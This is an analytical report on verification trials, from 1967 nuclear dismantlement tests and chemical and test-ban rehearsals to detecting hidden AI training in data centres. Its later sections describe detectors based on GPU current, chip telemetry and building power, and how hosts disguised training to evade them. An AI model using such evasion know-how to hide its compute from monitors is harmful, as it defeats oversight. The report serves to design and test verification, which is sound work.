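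The agency called this a substantial risk for the evader. Cliff and colleagues add that a host who cheated 20 times, with a 4% risk each time, would have a 56% chance of being caught at least once. That figure assumes the attempts are independent, but the history of the test suggests they were not. Most detections followed a breakdown in the doctored equipment or a staff mistake. In one case, a technician remarked in front of the inspectors that someone had changed part of an instrument overnight. The organisers repaired the faults and briefed the technicians, and the last team, three professional scientists from the Oak Ridge contractor, caught none of 12 falsifications. A host that rehearsed first would probably face a risk well below 4%.

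This failure may have mattered more than the missed fakes. The commission's staff had doubted the test's value from the start, partly because the government had already decided that the weapons need not be real as long as the agreed amount of material changed hands. Inspectors would then have to verify the uranium and plutonium, which was the task they performed worst. The agency recommended that inspectors analyse samples in laboratories under their own control.

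### The trouble with counting secrets

The total of 112 items overstates how much the highest access revealed, because the specialists counted a fact again each time it was revealed at another site or in another way. Inspectors with the highest access saw 60 different facts, and those with the lowest saw 33. The number of distinct facts therefore not quite doubled from the lowest access to the highest, while the raw count more than tripled.

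A count also treats a minor dimension and the layout of a thermonuclear weapon as equals. The agency knew this, and after the test it asked a panel of anonymous weapons experts to score what the information at each level would be worth to a foreign country. They averaged the value to a nuclear power such as the Soviet Union and to a country without nuclear weapons such as Sweden:

| Access | Correct calls, including the later paper exercise | Experts' average score for information revealed |
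|---|---|---|
| A1 | 53% | 8.6 |
| A2 | 67% | 18.1 |
| A3 | 71% | 27.4 |
| A4 | 80% | 97.2 |
| A5 (full access to dismantling, on paper only) | 100% | 445.2 |

In the paper exercise, five new teams from the commission's laboratories worked from the recorded data. At level A5, which the field test did not include, they identified every weapon correctly. Going from 80% to 100% would therefore have meant giving up more than three times as much secrecy, on the experts' scale, as reaching 80% did.

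These scores are better than a plain count, but they depend heavily on who does the scoring. Weapon designers tended to rate design features highly, while intelligence specialists favoured facts that would help an enemy build countermeasures. A few very high scores for complete weapon designs also raised the average for A5. The disagreement over Geiger counters was sharper. The commission's staff wrote that even these revealed "extremely sensitive" design information, yet the expert panel ranked the location of nuclear materials as the least important category. The staff wanted as little access as possible, which gave them a reason to stress the danger, but they also knew the weapons well. The test provides no way to tell who was right.

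Some valuable information was not on the list. The experts thought a foreign government would gain from a close look at the outside of a range of weapons, even where their shapes were unclassified.

Inspectors can also work out secrets after an inspection. The analysts searched the inspectors' notes, sketches and photographs and found, on average, 56% of the exposed items, including those the inspectors had recorded without recognising. A foreign intelligence service would probably find more, since it could study the same photographs for years and compare them with other sources. The officers were not experts in classification, and they picked up more as they gained experience. Some correctly deduced the dimensions of a weapon's nuclear core from empty shipping containers that were unclassified on their own. One team collected a tiny radioactive sample in a work area that the plant had already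 cleaned, and laboratory analysis of it revealed another secret.

Several harmless observations can also become harmful when combined. In 1989, American scientists measured the radiation from a Soviet warhead aboard a cruiser in the Black Sea. They took only one reading, and their leader, Thomas Cochran, suggested this was deliberate, because a series of readings at different distances could have revealed sensitive details of the design. The 56% is therefore best read as a minimum. Even the specialists' full list may be incomplete, because it contains only the inferences they thought of.

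US officials concluded from the Cloud Gap tests that secure, verifiable dismantlement was a difficult and possibly insurmountable problem, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. The Federation's *DoE on Verifiable Dismantlement of Nuclear Warheads* notes that the US Department of Energy left Cloud Gap out of its 1990s summary of earlier dismantlement studies. By 2005 the test was "scarcely a footnote" (Federation of American Scientists, 2005).

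### Showing inspectors only a yes or no

If raw measurements would reveal too much, the host can use an *information barrier*, a device that takes the measurements and shows inspectors only the verdict. Britain and Norway built two prototypes and tested the idea in a dismantlement exercise in Norway in June 2009, after a preparatory visit in December 2008. To avoid spreading real secrets, they swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed host, Britain sent the inspectors, and the "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt instead of weapons material. The barrier recorded the energy of the gamma rays coming from a closed container, checked whether it matched the material the host had declared, lit a green or red lamp, and erased the measurement.

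The inspectors used the barrier four times, and it confirmed the declared material each time. They reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole dismantlement process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets. But the organisers staged no cheating, so the exercise could not measure the probability of detecting it. A barrier that always showed a green light would have given the same four results. The prototype checked only that the right kind of radioactive material was present. All four of the 1967 fakes contained uranium or plutonium, so a barrier that checked only for fissile material would have passed them all. An earlier design by the United States, Russia and the IAEA also checked the material's isotopic composition and whether there was enough of it, which would make a convincing fake harder to build.

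The evidence on secrecy is just as limited. The hosts covered sensitive equipment, issued numbered notepads and read the notes before releasing them. But they ran short of escorts and sometimes left inspectors alone with the containers. Through a misunderstanding, they also let the inspectors take measurements that their own staff should have taken. The hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, but nobody tested this by finding out what the inspectors had learned. The hosts had some reason to be careful, because at the preparatory visit the inspectors had asked to use the barrier on the bomb outside its container and admitted that they partly wanted a longer look at its shape.

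With an information barrier, both sides still have to trust the device. Its sensor measures everything, so the host worries that it might secretly store the data, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the lamp that shows the result. Cliff and colleagues suggest that the host build several copies and let the inspectors take some away to examine. Suppose the host builds ten, and the inspectors pick one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the examination reliably finds tampering, a host that rigged one copy would have a one-in-ten chance of getting away with it. A host that rigged two or more would always be caught, because at least one of them would be among the nine examined.

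### Scoring leakage in a data centre

The 1967 scoring method could be used in a data centre with a few changes. Before the trial, the organisers and the host would list the facts the host wants to protect, each as a question with a definite answer, such as how many layers the model has, what share of the chips serves the largest customer, or how often chips fail. The host and at least one outside expert would weight the questions separately. Because the judges in 1967 disagreed so much, the organisers would publish the results under each set of weights.

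Where possible, the organisers should invent the secrets, as Britain and Norway did with a fictional bomb. They could choose the size and design of the trial's models at random. The host would then risk nothing important, and nobody could answer correctly from press reports or industry gossip. Facts about the building can't be invented, so the host would have to disclose them to whoever marks the answers.

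The inspectors would then work at several levels of access, for instance:

- the site's total electricity use and a guided tour
- the electric current drawn by each rack of servers
- data from network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable
- activity logs, with the right to run samples of the work again.

An information barrier on any of these instruments would count as a separate level. Every level needs the same mix of honest runs and seeded violations. Each level also needs its own inspectors, because the 1967 teams examined weapons at more than one level and some of the improvement at the higher levels may have come from practice.

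A trial also needs varied violations. FT-34 recorded 720 calls on weapons, but these covered only nine designs, four of them fakes. By design, inspectors should have caught none of the fakes at A1, then 25%, 50% and 75% at the higher levels. The measured rates therefore partly reflect which four fakes the organisers happened to build.

After the inspection, a separate team would try to reconstruct the protected facts. It would get the inspectors' notes and instrument recordings, and it would interview the inspectors, because collecting a notepad does not erase what its owner remembers. It would need specialists in AI hardware and model design, and weeks rather than an afternoon. A control team would answer the same questions from public information alone. If there are *N* questions, and the control team answers *C* correctly and the reconstruction team *R*, then the share of the remaining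 secrets that the inspection gave away is

(*R* − *C*) / (*N* − *C*).

Suppose there are 40 questions and the control team gets 14 right. With data on rack current, the reconstruction team gets 17, so the inspection leaked 3 of the 26 secrets the control team missed, or about 12%. With network taps, the reconstruction team gets 27, so the inspection leaked 13 of the 26, or 50%. If rack current catches 70% of the seeded violations and network taps catch 85%, at the same false-alarm rate, the parties can see that network taps raise detection by 15 percentage points but reveal ten more of the host's secrets. They may still disagree about whether the extra detection is worth the leak, especially if one of the ten secrets is the design of the model.

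The reconstruction team should also write down anything else it infers, and the host should mark each inference as true or false and as harmless or sensitive. Without this step, the trial would miss leaks like the one from the empty shipping containers. A low score shows only that one team failed to extract much in the time it had, so the organisers can also keep the recordings, if the host agrees, and give them to new analysts later, as the agency did with its paper exercise. Counting the bits of data that leave the site would put a firmer limit on leakage, but it would not show whether those bits contain something sensitive, such as a customer's name, or something harmless, such as the speed of a cooling fan.

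## Host burden and time to a finding in chemical and test-ban rehearsals

The plants in the 1967 test belonged to the government that was running it. A ban on chemical weapons would also send inspectors into private factories, because many ingredients of these weapons have ordinary industrial uses. Inspections could disrupt a factory's supply to customers and expose processes that competitors would like to copy. Governments therefore rehearsed inspections at plants in their own countries before they concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. The organisation preparing for a ban on nuclear tests has since held much larger rehearsals. Both sets of rehearsals provide more evidence about the burden on hosts and the time needed to reach a finding than about the chance of detecting a violation.

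### Practice inspections before the chemical treaty

Lewis (1989), in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, reported from the negotiations in Geneva that the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had inspected their own chemical plants by March 1989. They wanted to learn how to check whether a plant was making chemicals for weapons, and to get private industry used to official visitors. Egypt, France and both German states also held trials. Ross, Sams and Wright (1991), in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, a study for the US arms-control agency, could draw on more than 40 of these national trial inspections at military and civilian sites.

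Britain concentrated on *challenge inspections*, which one state demands when it suspects another of breaking the treaty. They can take place at any site, declared or not, including military bases that hold secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Over two years the Ministry of Defence ran six practice challenge inspections at government sites. A minister told Parliament that the aim was to see whether Britain could demonstrate its compliance while protecting its security interests, and to draw lessons for the negotiations (Hansard, 1990). Britain later reported on practice inspections at civil chemical plants and on two it held jointly with Germany.

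The main difficulty arises when inspectors ask to enter a room and the host replies that it contains something secret but lawful. Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation, discussed two solutions in *Inspections on Request* (1990). Negotiators can fix the limits of access in advance, which avoids arguments during the inspection but also tells a cheat where to hide things. Or the two sides can settle each case on the spot, an approach known as *managed access*. The host might cover a piece of equipment, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. Both solutions have drawbacks, and Cooper wrote of "unhappy inspectors" in the British exercises.

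The treaty included managed access, which allows a host to remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way. Britain presented the results of its six inspections in Geneva in July 1990, two years before the text was final, so the rehearsals probably helped shape these rules, though other governments had their own reasons to want them.

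Managed access makes inspectors less likely to find evidence. If the evidence is in one of 20 rooms and inspectors may choose 5 to enter, they have a 25% chance of entering the right one. Managed access also takes time to negotiate. A challenge inspection may last up to 84 hours, so seven disputes that each hold up the whole team for three hours would use a quarter of that time.

### Counting inspector-days

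Ross and colleagues used the trials to estimate how many inspectors the new treaty organisation would need. Their unit was the *on-site inspector-day*, one inspector working at a site for one day.

| Site | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of chemical weapons | 50 | 25 |
| Former weapons production plant | 25 | 10–15 |
| Commercial plant making closely controlled ingredients | 25 | 25 |
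| Small plant permitted to make banned chemicals, e.g. for research | 10–20 | 10–20 |

The figure for commercial plants was realistic. The final treaty limits a routine inspection of such a plant to 96 hours, so six inspectors staying all four days would use 24 inspector-days.

The total was much harder to estimate, because nobody knew how many plants there were. Analysts' assumptions at the time ranged from 70 to 200 commercial plants in this category worldwide. At 25 inspector-days each, these plants would require 1,750 to 5,000 inspector-days a year. If an inspector can spend 100 days a year on site, the organisation would need 18 to 50 inspectors. Timing the trial inspections more precisely would not have narrowed this range.

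Ross and colleagues also noted that negotiators had settled neither the equipment nor the inspection procedures, which determine the team's size and length of stay. The two depend on each other, since instruments that run unattended can replace some visits. An AI trial has the same problem. If the organisers let the procedure change from one run to the next, the average hours worked will not reflect any procedure that anybody intends to use.

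Stationing inspectors at a site permanently takes far more inspector time than sending them on visits. For plants that destroy chemical weapons, Ross and colleagues expected a dedicated team of 10 to 20 people for as long as the work lasted. At 220 working days each, that comes to between 2,200 and 4,400 inspector-days a year, roughly 90 to 180 times the figure for a commercial plant. The staffing of an AI agreement will therefore depend more on whether inspectors live near the data centre or visit it than on any time saved within a visit.

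An inspector-day on site also leaves out most of the labour, which includes travel, preparation, report writing and everything done by the host's staff. The trials left out some of the inspectors' work too, because each state used only its own citizens. Ross and colleagues pointed out that an international team needs interpreters and more detailed procedures. Its escorts may also be slower to give access, because they and the inspectors do not answer to the same government.

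### What routine inspections require of a company

Once the treaty was in force, companies had to accept inspections. In the United States, the BIS, the part of the Commerce Department that handles inspections, hosted 67 at industry sites between May 2000 and February 2006. By then it had also sent the treaty organisation about 7,400 declarations and amendments, roughly 110 for every inspection. Most are surely much less work than a visit, but a trial that counts the host's work only from the inspectors' arrival would miss all of them. For AI, the equivalent is the register of chips and workloads that a host would have to keep up to date all year.

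BIS advises a company preparing for a visit to check its own declaration, identify its confidential information and prepare a briefing. The briefing covers the chemistry of the declared activities, where the records are, which areas are unsafe to enter, and a proposed plan with times and staff. Companies in Britain get one to five days' notice of a routine inspection, according to the *CWC inspection guide* (2001), so a company that has not done most of this work beforehand will struggle to finish it in time.

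American rules also provide a format for measuring burden. Within 90 days of an inspection, a company must report its total costs to the BIS, preferably separating staff time (production, administrative and legal), the cost of producing records, and the cost of any shutdown. A trial should make this breakdown compulsory because different costs need different remedies. Suppose two hosts each report costs of $200,000, one for lawyers and the other for an idle production line. A standard contract could save the first host money, but the second would need a different method of inspection.

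### The 2014 exercise in Jordan

The nuclear-test ban has a different problem because its inspectors have never carried out a real inspection. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a global network of sensors, but inspectors can search a suspected test site only once the treaty takes effect. Until then, the CTBTO tests its inspectors in Integrated Field Exercises, which combine transport, search and analysis in one simulated inspection.

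The CTBTO held its first integrated field exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and its second in Jordan in November and December 2014. In between, its staff practised particular techniques in smaller exercises in Austria and Hungary and ran field tests in Jordan, according to CTBTO's *High level group observes IFE14's field activities* (2014). Holding the smaller exercises before the one in Jordan makes sense, because a detector failure in a small exercise delays a few specialists by a day, but the same failure in the 2014 exercise would have held up people from dozens of countries.

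In the scenario, sensors picked up a seismic signal and an unexplained radioactive gas. On 4 November a fictional state, Aluvia, asked for an inspection of its fictional neighbour, Maridia. The CTBTO then had six days to move about 200 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment from Austria to Jordan.

Forty inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area the treaty allows, using 15 of its 17 permitted techniques. The field period was 30 days, although a real inspection could last 130. People worked 12 to 14 hours a day to make up for this, according to Arms Control Association's *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*

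These 13-hour days show why a trial should log hours rather than days. Forty inspectors over 30 days make 1,200 inspector-days, and all 200 experts make 6,000 person-days. At 13 hours each, those 6,000 person-days contain as much work as 9,750 eight-hour days. An inspectorate that planned its staffing from the 6,000 figure would have too few people, unless it expected them to work 13-hour days for four months.

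The cost of the exercise is uncertain. Kimball (2014), in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, gives an estimate of $10.3 million, including equipment and services donated by nine states and the European Union. The CTBTO press release *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise begins in Jordan* (2014) puts the donations alone at about $10 million. These figures are hard to reconcile unless one of them omits something large, such as the salaries of the CTBTO's own staff. If the $10.3 million figure is right, each inspector-day cost about $8,600, but that includes the costs of staging an exercise, which a real inspection would not have.

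Accounts differ even on the number of participants. Labak, Chiappini and colleagues (2016) report more than 250 experts from about 50 countries, while other accounts report 200 from 44, probably because Labak and colleagues included people working on the exercise in Austria. Analysts at headquarters are easy to leave out when adding up the burden of an inspection, and an AI verifier may have more of them than inspectors on site.

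### What one large exercise can establish

When the exercise ended, the head of the CTBTO, Lassina Zerbo, said it had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". This claim, reported in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), is the organiser's assessment of its own exercise and is much stronger than the evidence supports.

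Even if the inspectors did everything right, the exercise would be one success in one attempt, which rules out only detection probabilities below 5% at 95% confidence. Three successes in three such exercises would rule out probabilities below about 37%. The organisation took 18 years to hold three, and each attempt costs $10 million, so no inspectorate will ever measure a detection probability this way.

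The Jordan exercise could test how well the parts of an inspection work together, including whether the equipment arrives within six days, whether tired people using 15 techniques can combine their data, and how much labour the whole inspection takes. The weak points seem to have been in this coordination. In a paper comparing the 2008 and 2014 exercises, Federica Petrucci and fellow researchers recommended better logistics and data integration, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

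An AI programme can accordingly divide its measurements between two kinds of trial. Hundreds of short runs with seeded violations, on modest hardware, would give the detection probability and the false-alarm rate. One or two full rehearsals, with travel, escorts, lawyers and a disputed alarm, would give the burden on the host and the time to a result. A single event meant to measure all six quantities would have either too few runs to estimate the rates or runs too simple to resemble an inspection.

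### The 2026 exercise in Namibia

The third exercise took place twelve years after Jordan. The CTBTO had first approved Sri Lanka as host for 2025, but the exercise moved to the Erongo region of Namibia, with field activities scheduled from 10 October to 20 November 2026. About 250 people took part and the equipment again weighed about 150 tonnes, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026) puts the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars, very roughly US$9 million.

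Several features of the design would suit an AI trial. The inspectors had to search about 900 square kilometres for sites that the organisers had planted, the equivalent of seeded violations. Planting several sites gives the evaluators more to score than a single success or failure. If inspectors find 9 of 12, the evaluators can look for what the three they missed had in common.

An external task force worked on the scenario, and external evaluators took part in the exercise, which keeps the people being tested separate from those running the test. The region has uranium-rich soil and a large uranium mine, as Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) notes, so inspectors had to rule out innocent sources of radiation. This may have made the test harder. A data centre used for an AI trial should likewise run some lawful work that resembles training, or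 the trial will understate the false-alarm rate.

The long gap between exercises is a weakness. Inspectors who took part in the Jordan exercise in their forties may have retired, and the instruments have changed. The planners of the Namibian exercise wanted to show that existing capabilities had been maintained and to test new ones. AI hardware changes much faster than seismometers, so a full rehearsal from twelve years earlier would be almost useless for estimating the staff time needed at a current data centre.

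### From notice to an agreed finding

Both treaties set deadlines for only part of the time it takes to reach a result. For a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty, the team gives 12 hours' notice before it arrives. The host must grant access within 120 hours of the notice at an undeclared site, or 100 hours at a declared one, as a British minister explained in Hansard's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. If the host used all 120 hours and the inspectors then used their full 84 hours, they would leave eight and a half days after the notice. The final report is due up to 30 days later. The treaty organisation's member states must then decide what the report means, and they could fail to agree even with a deadline.

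The tolerable delay depends on how long the evidence lasts. Xenon-133, one of the radioactive gases that escape from an underground nuclear test, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. About 45% is left if inspectors arrive six days after a test, and about 2% if they arrive after 30 days, so there is a physical reason for the six-day deadline.

Evidence in a data centre can disappear much faster. A host could delete its logs during the 120 hours that the chemical treaty allows before access. An AI agreement would need records that exist before the notice and that the host cannot alter afterwards. A trial can test this by having the red team start removing evidence as soon as the notice arrives.

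The organisers should record the time of each step separately: the notice, the arrival, the first real access, the end of the checks, the verifier's finding, the host's reply, and both sides' acceptance of a conclusion. Suppose a trial takes 20 days from notice to agreement, including one day for the instruments and 11 days for the host's lawyers to reply. A deadline for replies would save far more time than doubling the speed of the instruments, which would save only half a day.

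Some disputes will still be open when the trial ends, and the organisers must not drop them from the results. If eight disputes took two hours each and two were still open after 60 hours, reporting only that resolved disputes took two hours on average would be accurate but badly misleading. The organisers should list the open disputes as lasting "at least 60 hours" and report the median for all ten, which is two hours, along with the fact that a fifth were never settled. An agreement is more likely to break down over those two disputes than over the other eight.

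### A log for both sides

The following log is for an invented inspection of a data centre, in which six inspectors spend four eight-hour days on site:

| Task | Inspectors' hours | Host's hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 96 | 240 |
| Checks, and escorting the inspectors | 120 | 160 |
| Finding and explaining records | 36 | 120 |
| Access disputes | 36 | 30 |
| Writing the report, and replying to it | 112 | 50 |
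| Total | 400 | 600 |

This inspection took 24 inspector-days, or 192 hours, by the measure that Ross and colleagues used. The two sides together worked 1,000 hours, so the measure captures less than a fifth of the labour. The largest item is the host's preparation, which the inspectors never see. The host therefore has to keep its own half of the log, and an independent party should check a sample of the entries, since a host that dislikes inspections has a reason to overstate its hours.

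Interruptions need a separate entry because they idle machines as well as people. The entry should record how many chips were affected and for how long, since a one-hour pause is far more disruptive on the whole cluster than on eight chips. It should also record whether the chips would otherwise have been in use, because an inspection during planned maintenance may not take any computing time from the host.

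For each access dispute, the log should record what the inspectors asked for, why the host refused, what it offered instead, how long the dispute lasted, and whether the inspectors could still check the claim afterwards. The last item matters most because a dispute that ended in ten minutes because the inspectors gave up would look like a success if only delays were recorded. The log should also include classified disclosures, which FT-34 tracked, since a host can usually shorten a dispute by revealing more.

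### Willing hosts

Every host in these rehearsals was willing. The governments in the chemical trials chose their own plants, and Jordan and Namibia agreed to their exercises long in advance. The CTBTO spent about four years preparing for the exercise in Jordan before it had to show it could move its equipment in six days. A conference abstract, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), calls this artificiality inevitable and mentions the "extended luxury" of choosing the location.

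A volunteer host has its records ready, sends its most helpful staff and wants the trial to succeed, whereas an unwilling host can be slow without breaking any rule. If a volunteer grants access after 10 hours and the agreement permits 120, the measured delay is a twelfth of what a reluctant host could legally impose, and a host that refuses access can prolong the delay indefinitely.

A trial could take more staff hours than later inspections, even though it has fewer delays and disputes. Volunteers sometimes prepare far more than they would for a routine visit because important people are watching. Namibia expected about 80 ambassadors, officials and other senior guests, and hosting them takes time unrelated to inspection. First inspections are also slow for everyone.

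Routine chemical inspections partly correct for this, since the law obliges companies to accept them, but most of those companies have nothing to hide. According to the British guide, by 2001, four years after the treaty took effect, no state had received a challenge inspection, the kind a host is most likely to resist. Britain and others were still holding practice inspections to help the inspectorate prepare.

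Organisers can make a trial more demanding by recruiting several volunteer sites and drawing one by lot a day before the inspection. They can also run the same inspection twice, once with a cooperative host and once with a host team whose lawyers are told to use every delay and objection the rules permit. If the cooperative inspection takes 5 days and the obstructive one takes 19, the parties learn that a host can add 14 days without breaking the rules, and they can tighten the rules before a real dispute.

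## Detection and false alarms in the GPU current experiment

The exercise in Jordan produced a single success. In the GPU current experiment, by contrast, Kimpson staged nearly 200 violations in one day by hiding short bursts of training among permitted work on one chip. These violations, together with several hours of work without violations, are enough to estimate a detection probability and a false-alarm rate. The detector caught every violation, but both estimates are still very uncertain.

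### Sensing work through a power cable

Kimpson measured the current with a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire that closes around a cable without electrical contact. A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil proportional to how fast the current changes. Adding up this voltage over time gives the rise and fall of the current. A steady current induces no voltage, so the coil can detect how a workload's current varies but cannot measure the total electricity the workload uses.

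A training step has three phases: a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of data; a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change; and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Inference consists only of forward passes. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the same kind of coil on the same type of chip, an Nvidia H200, and found that the optimiser update made training especially easy to recognise. Memory speed probably limits this phase, so the chip does less arithmetic and the current dips briefly.

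Inference also varies, because its two stages load the chip differently. The chip's arithmetic speed limits *prefill*, when the model processes the prompt, and its memory speed limits *decode*, when the model generates the answer. A detector trained only on decode may not recognise prefill as inference.

### Learning what is permitted

Most detectors of hidden training are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of training and of other work. They can miss a disguise unlike any of their examples. Scher and Thiergart proposed instead that an inspector with temporary access to the host's code confirm that the host was running its usual, permitted workloads, and record measurements such as power draw. If later measurements differed from these, the inspector would review the code again. Hidden training would then have to look like particular permitted workloads to escape notice, which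 is harder than just not looking like training.

Kimpson found no earlier test of this idea that used sensors outside the chip, and tried it with a *one-class model*, which learns a single category and flags anything unlike it. The model took five-second windows of current, each described by 25 numbers that capture the pattern of the fluctuations but not their strength.

The model was an *isolation forest* of 500 random trees. Each tree picks one of the 25 numbers, splits the permitted windows at a random value of that number, and repeats this until every window is separated. An unusual window takes fewer splits to isolate than a typical one, which has many near neighbours, so a new window that the trees isolate in few splits gets a high score.

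Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of permitted work. During continuous monitoring, a new window began every second. An alarm started only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold, and it ended after five windows in a row fell below it.

An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared computing unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged a run that trained a model but discarded every update. The method therefore suits only an agreement that requires the host to declare everything it runs.

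### The recordings and the results

The recordings cover 62 runs totaling 23.4 hours, all on one H200, with one small language model of 168 million parameters. The permitted work was decode, prefill and idling. The other recordings covered non-AI computing, undisguised training, and training under five disguises: taking turns with inference, running alongside it, irregular timing, padding and a lower power limit. Kimpson developed the detector on recordings from several days, tested it on a later day, and set the threshold with recordings from the day after that.

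On the development recordings, the model flagged every window of training that ran alongside inference and at least 99.9% of windows under each of the other disguises. On the test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

Kimpson then ran the model as a continuous monitor over the test day, which contained 192 episodes of hidden training lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median delay from the first training step to the alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. When the threshold was varied so that between 1% and 10% of the calibration windows exceeded it, the monitor still detected 188 episodes and raised at most four false alarms.

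These results come from a narrow set of tests. All 188 episodes used the same disguise, alternating training with inference. Only three recordings covered training that ran at the same time as inference, and Kimpson scored them window by window, not as episodes in a continuous test. Nobody adjusted the disguises after seeing how the detector worked.

In 47 of the 188 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. An alarm can outlast the training that triggered it by about ten seconds, so some of these alarms were probably left over from the previous episode. Kimpson counted these episodes as detections only if the monitor had been mostly quiet in the gaps between episodes. Without a rule like this, a monitor that was always in alarm would score 100%.

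The number of false alarms depends heavily on the alarm rule. If 0.6% of decode windows exceed the threshold, an hour of decode contains about four such windows, but the monitor raised no alarm on decode because those windows never came close enough together. Across all the decode recordings, the only windows above the threshold were at the very start of a run. A host that restarts its servers often might therefore see more flags than one that runs them steadily, so a trial should count restarts as well as hours.

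### What 188 catches and one false alarm support

Suppose the monitor misses a share *m* of episodes, and whether it misses one has no bearing on the next. Its chance of catching all 188 is then

(1 − *m*)¹⁸⁸.

The chance of a perfect score falls to 5% when the true miss rate *m* is about 1.6%, and is lower still for higher miss rates, so 1.6% is the 95% upper bound on *m*. To lower the bound to 1%, a trial would need 299 episodes without a miss, or 473 with one.

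The assumption of independence is doubtful because the 188 episodes came from only seven recordings, made on one day with one model and one chip. If the episodes in each recording were all detected or all missed together, the experiment amounts to seven detections in seven attempts, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 35%. The episodes were probably not that closely linked, but the count of 188 doesn't show how closely they were.

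For false alarms, the calculation uses time instead of a number of attempts. If alarms come at random at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), and the chance of at most one is e^(−*rT*)(1 + *rT*). A 95% interval excludes rates that would give less than a 2.5% chance of at most the observed number of alarms, or less than a 2.5% chance of at least that number. For one alarm in 8.8 hours, the interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.63 per hour, so the true rate could be anywhere from one false alarm every two weeks to one every 95 minutes.

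| Result | What it supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No misses in 188 independent episodes | Miss rate below 1.6% |
| No misses in the 141 episodes that raised a new alarm | Miss rate below 2.1% |
| No misses in 7 recordings, each counted as one attempt | Miss rate below 35% |
| 1 false alarm in 8.8 hours of all permitted work | Between 0.003 and 0.63 per hour |
| No false alarms in 0.475 hours of decode | Below 6.3 per hour |

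The last row is the most relevant to a working data centre. About 95% of the 8.8 hours was idle time, and the only false alarm occurred then. The chip spent less than half an hour on decode, which is too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. The test day included no prefill, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for it.

More hours of testing would help, but a low false-alarm rate takes a long time to demonstrate. To show that a chip doing ordinary work raises fewer than one false alarm a day, organisers need 72 hours of that work without an alarm. To show fewer than one a year, they need three years on one chip, or 11 days on 100 chips if the chips' alarms are independent. A frontier cluster, with many thousands of chips, would need a per-chip rate at least that low.

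The detection figure covers only the disguises tried, as with the four kinds of fake in 1967. Even if Kimpson's five were a random sample of all the disguises a host might think of, catching all five would be consistent with up to 45% of disguises succeeding.

### Other detectors and harder disguises

A classifier's ability to detect hidden training can depend heavily on how the training is disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces of genuine work, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI workload. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models left out of its training data. They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises, each of which reduced the host's training speed by 28–69%. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99%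 of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88%, depending on the model, under the one that spread small model updates thinly through ordinary inference. Adding a rule that detects the dip of the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%.

The extra rule is promising, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it after finding the weakness, and a real host could respond with a new disguise. Kimpson's recordings do not include the original disguise, which caused earlier detectors the most trouble, so the one-class model has not been tested on it.

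The 97% accuracy is also a weak measure of false alarms. More than half of the genuine traces came from training and only 170 came from inference. At 97% accuracy, the classifier made about 28 errors in 930 traces. If all of these were inference traces mistaken for training, the false-alarm rate on inference would be about 16%. Trials should report errors separately for each kind of work, because overall accuracy depends on the mix of work tested.

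Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, rather than using an external sensor. They took readings once a second on nine types of GPU. Over about 117 GPU-hours, their classifier was 98.2% accurate, with a false-positive rate of 3.06%. With 30-second windows, that rate would produce nearly four false flags an hour on each chip, before applying any rule that requires several flags in a row.

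Rahman and Tajdari also ran a five-round contest, inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to catch them. In the final round, the evader could examine the existing classifier, whose detection rate fell as low as 6% on some disguises. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise used in retraining, but only 43–87% of training under new disguises of this type. A trial that reported only the score after retraining would therefore overstate how well the classifier copes with a new opponent. The counters also depend on hardware and software that the host controls. Rahman and Tajdari say their results apply to a host that owns the chips only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings, whereas an external coil does not depend on the host's software being trustworthy.

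Metering the power supply to a whole building would take less equipment than putting a coil on every GPU. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this signal and wrote a program to track the cycle as it speeds up and slows down. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of meter readings taken at least twice a second.

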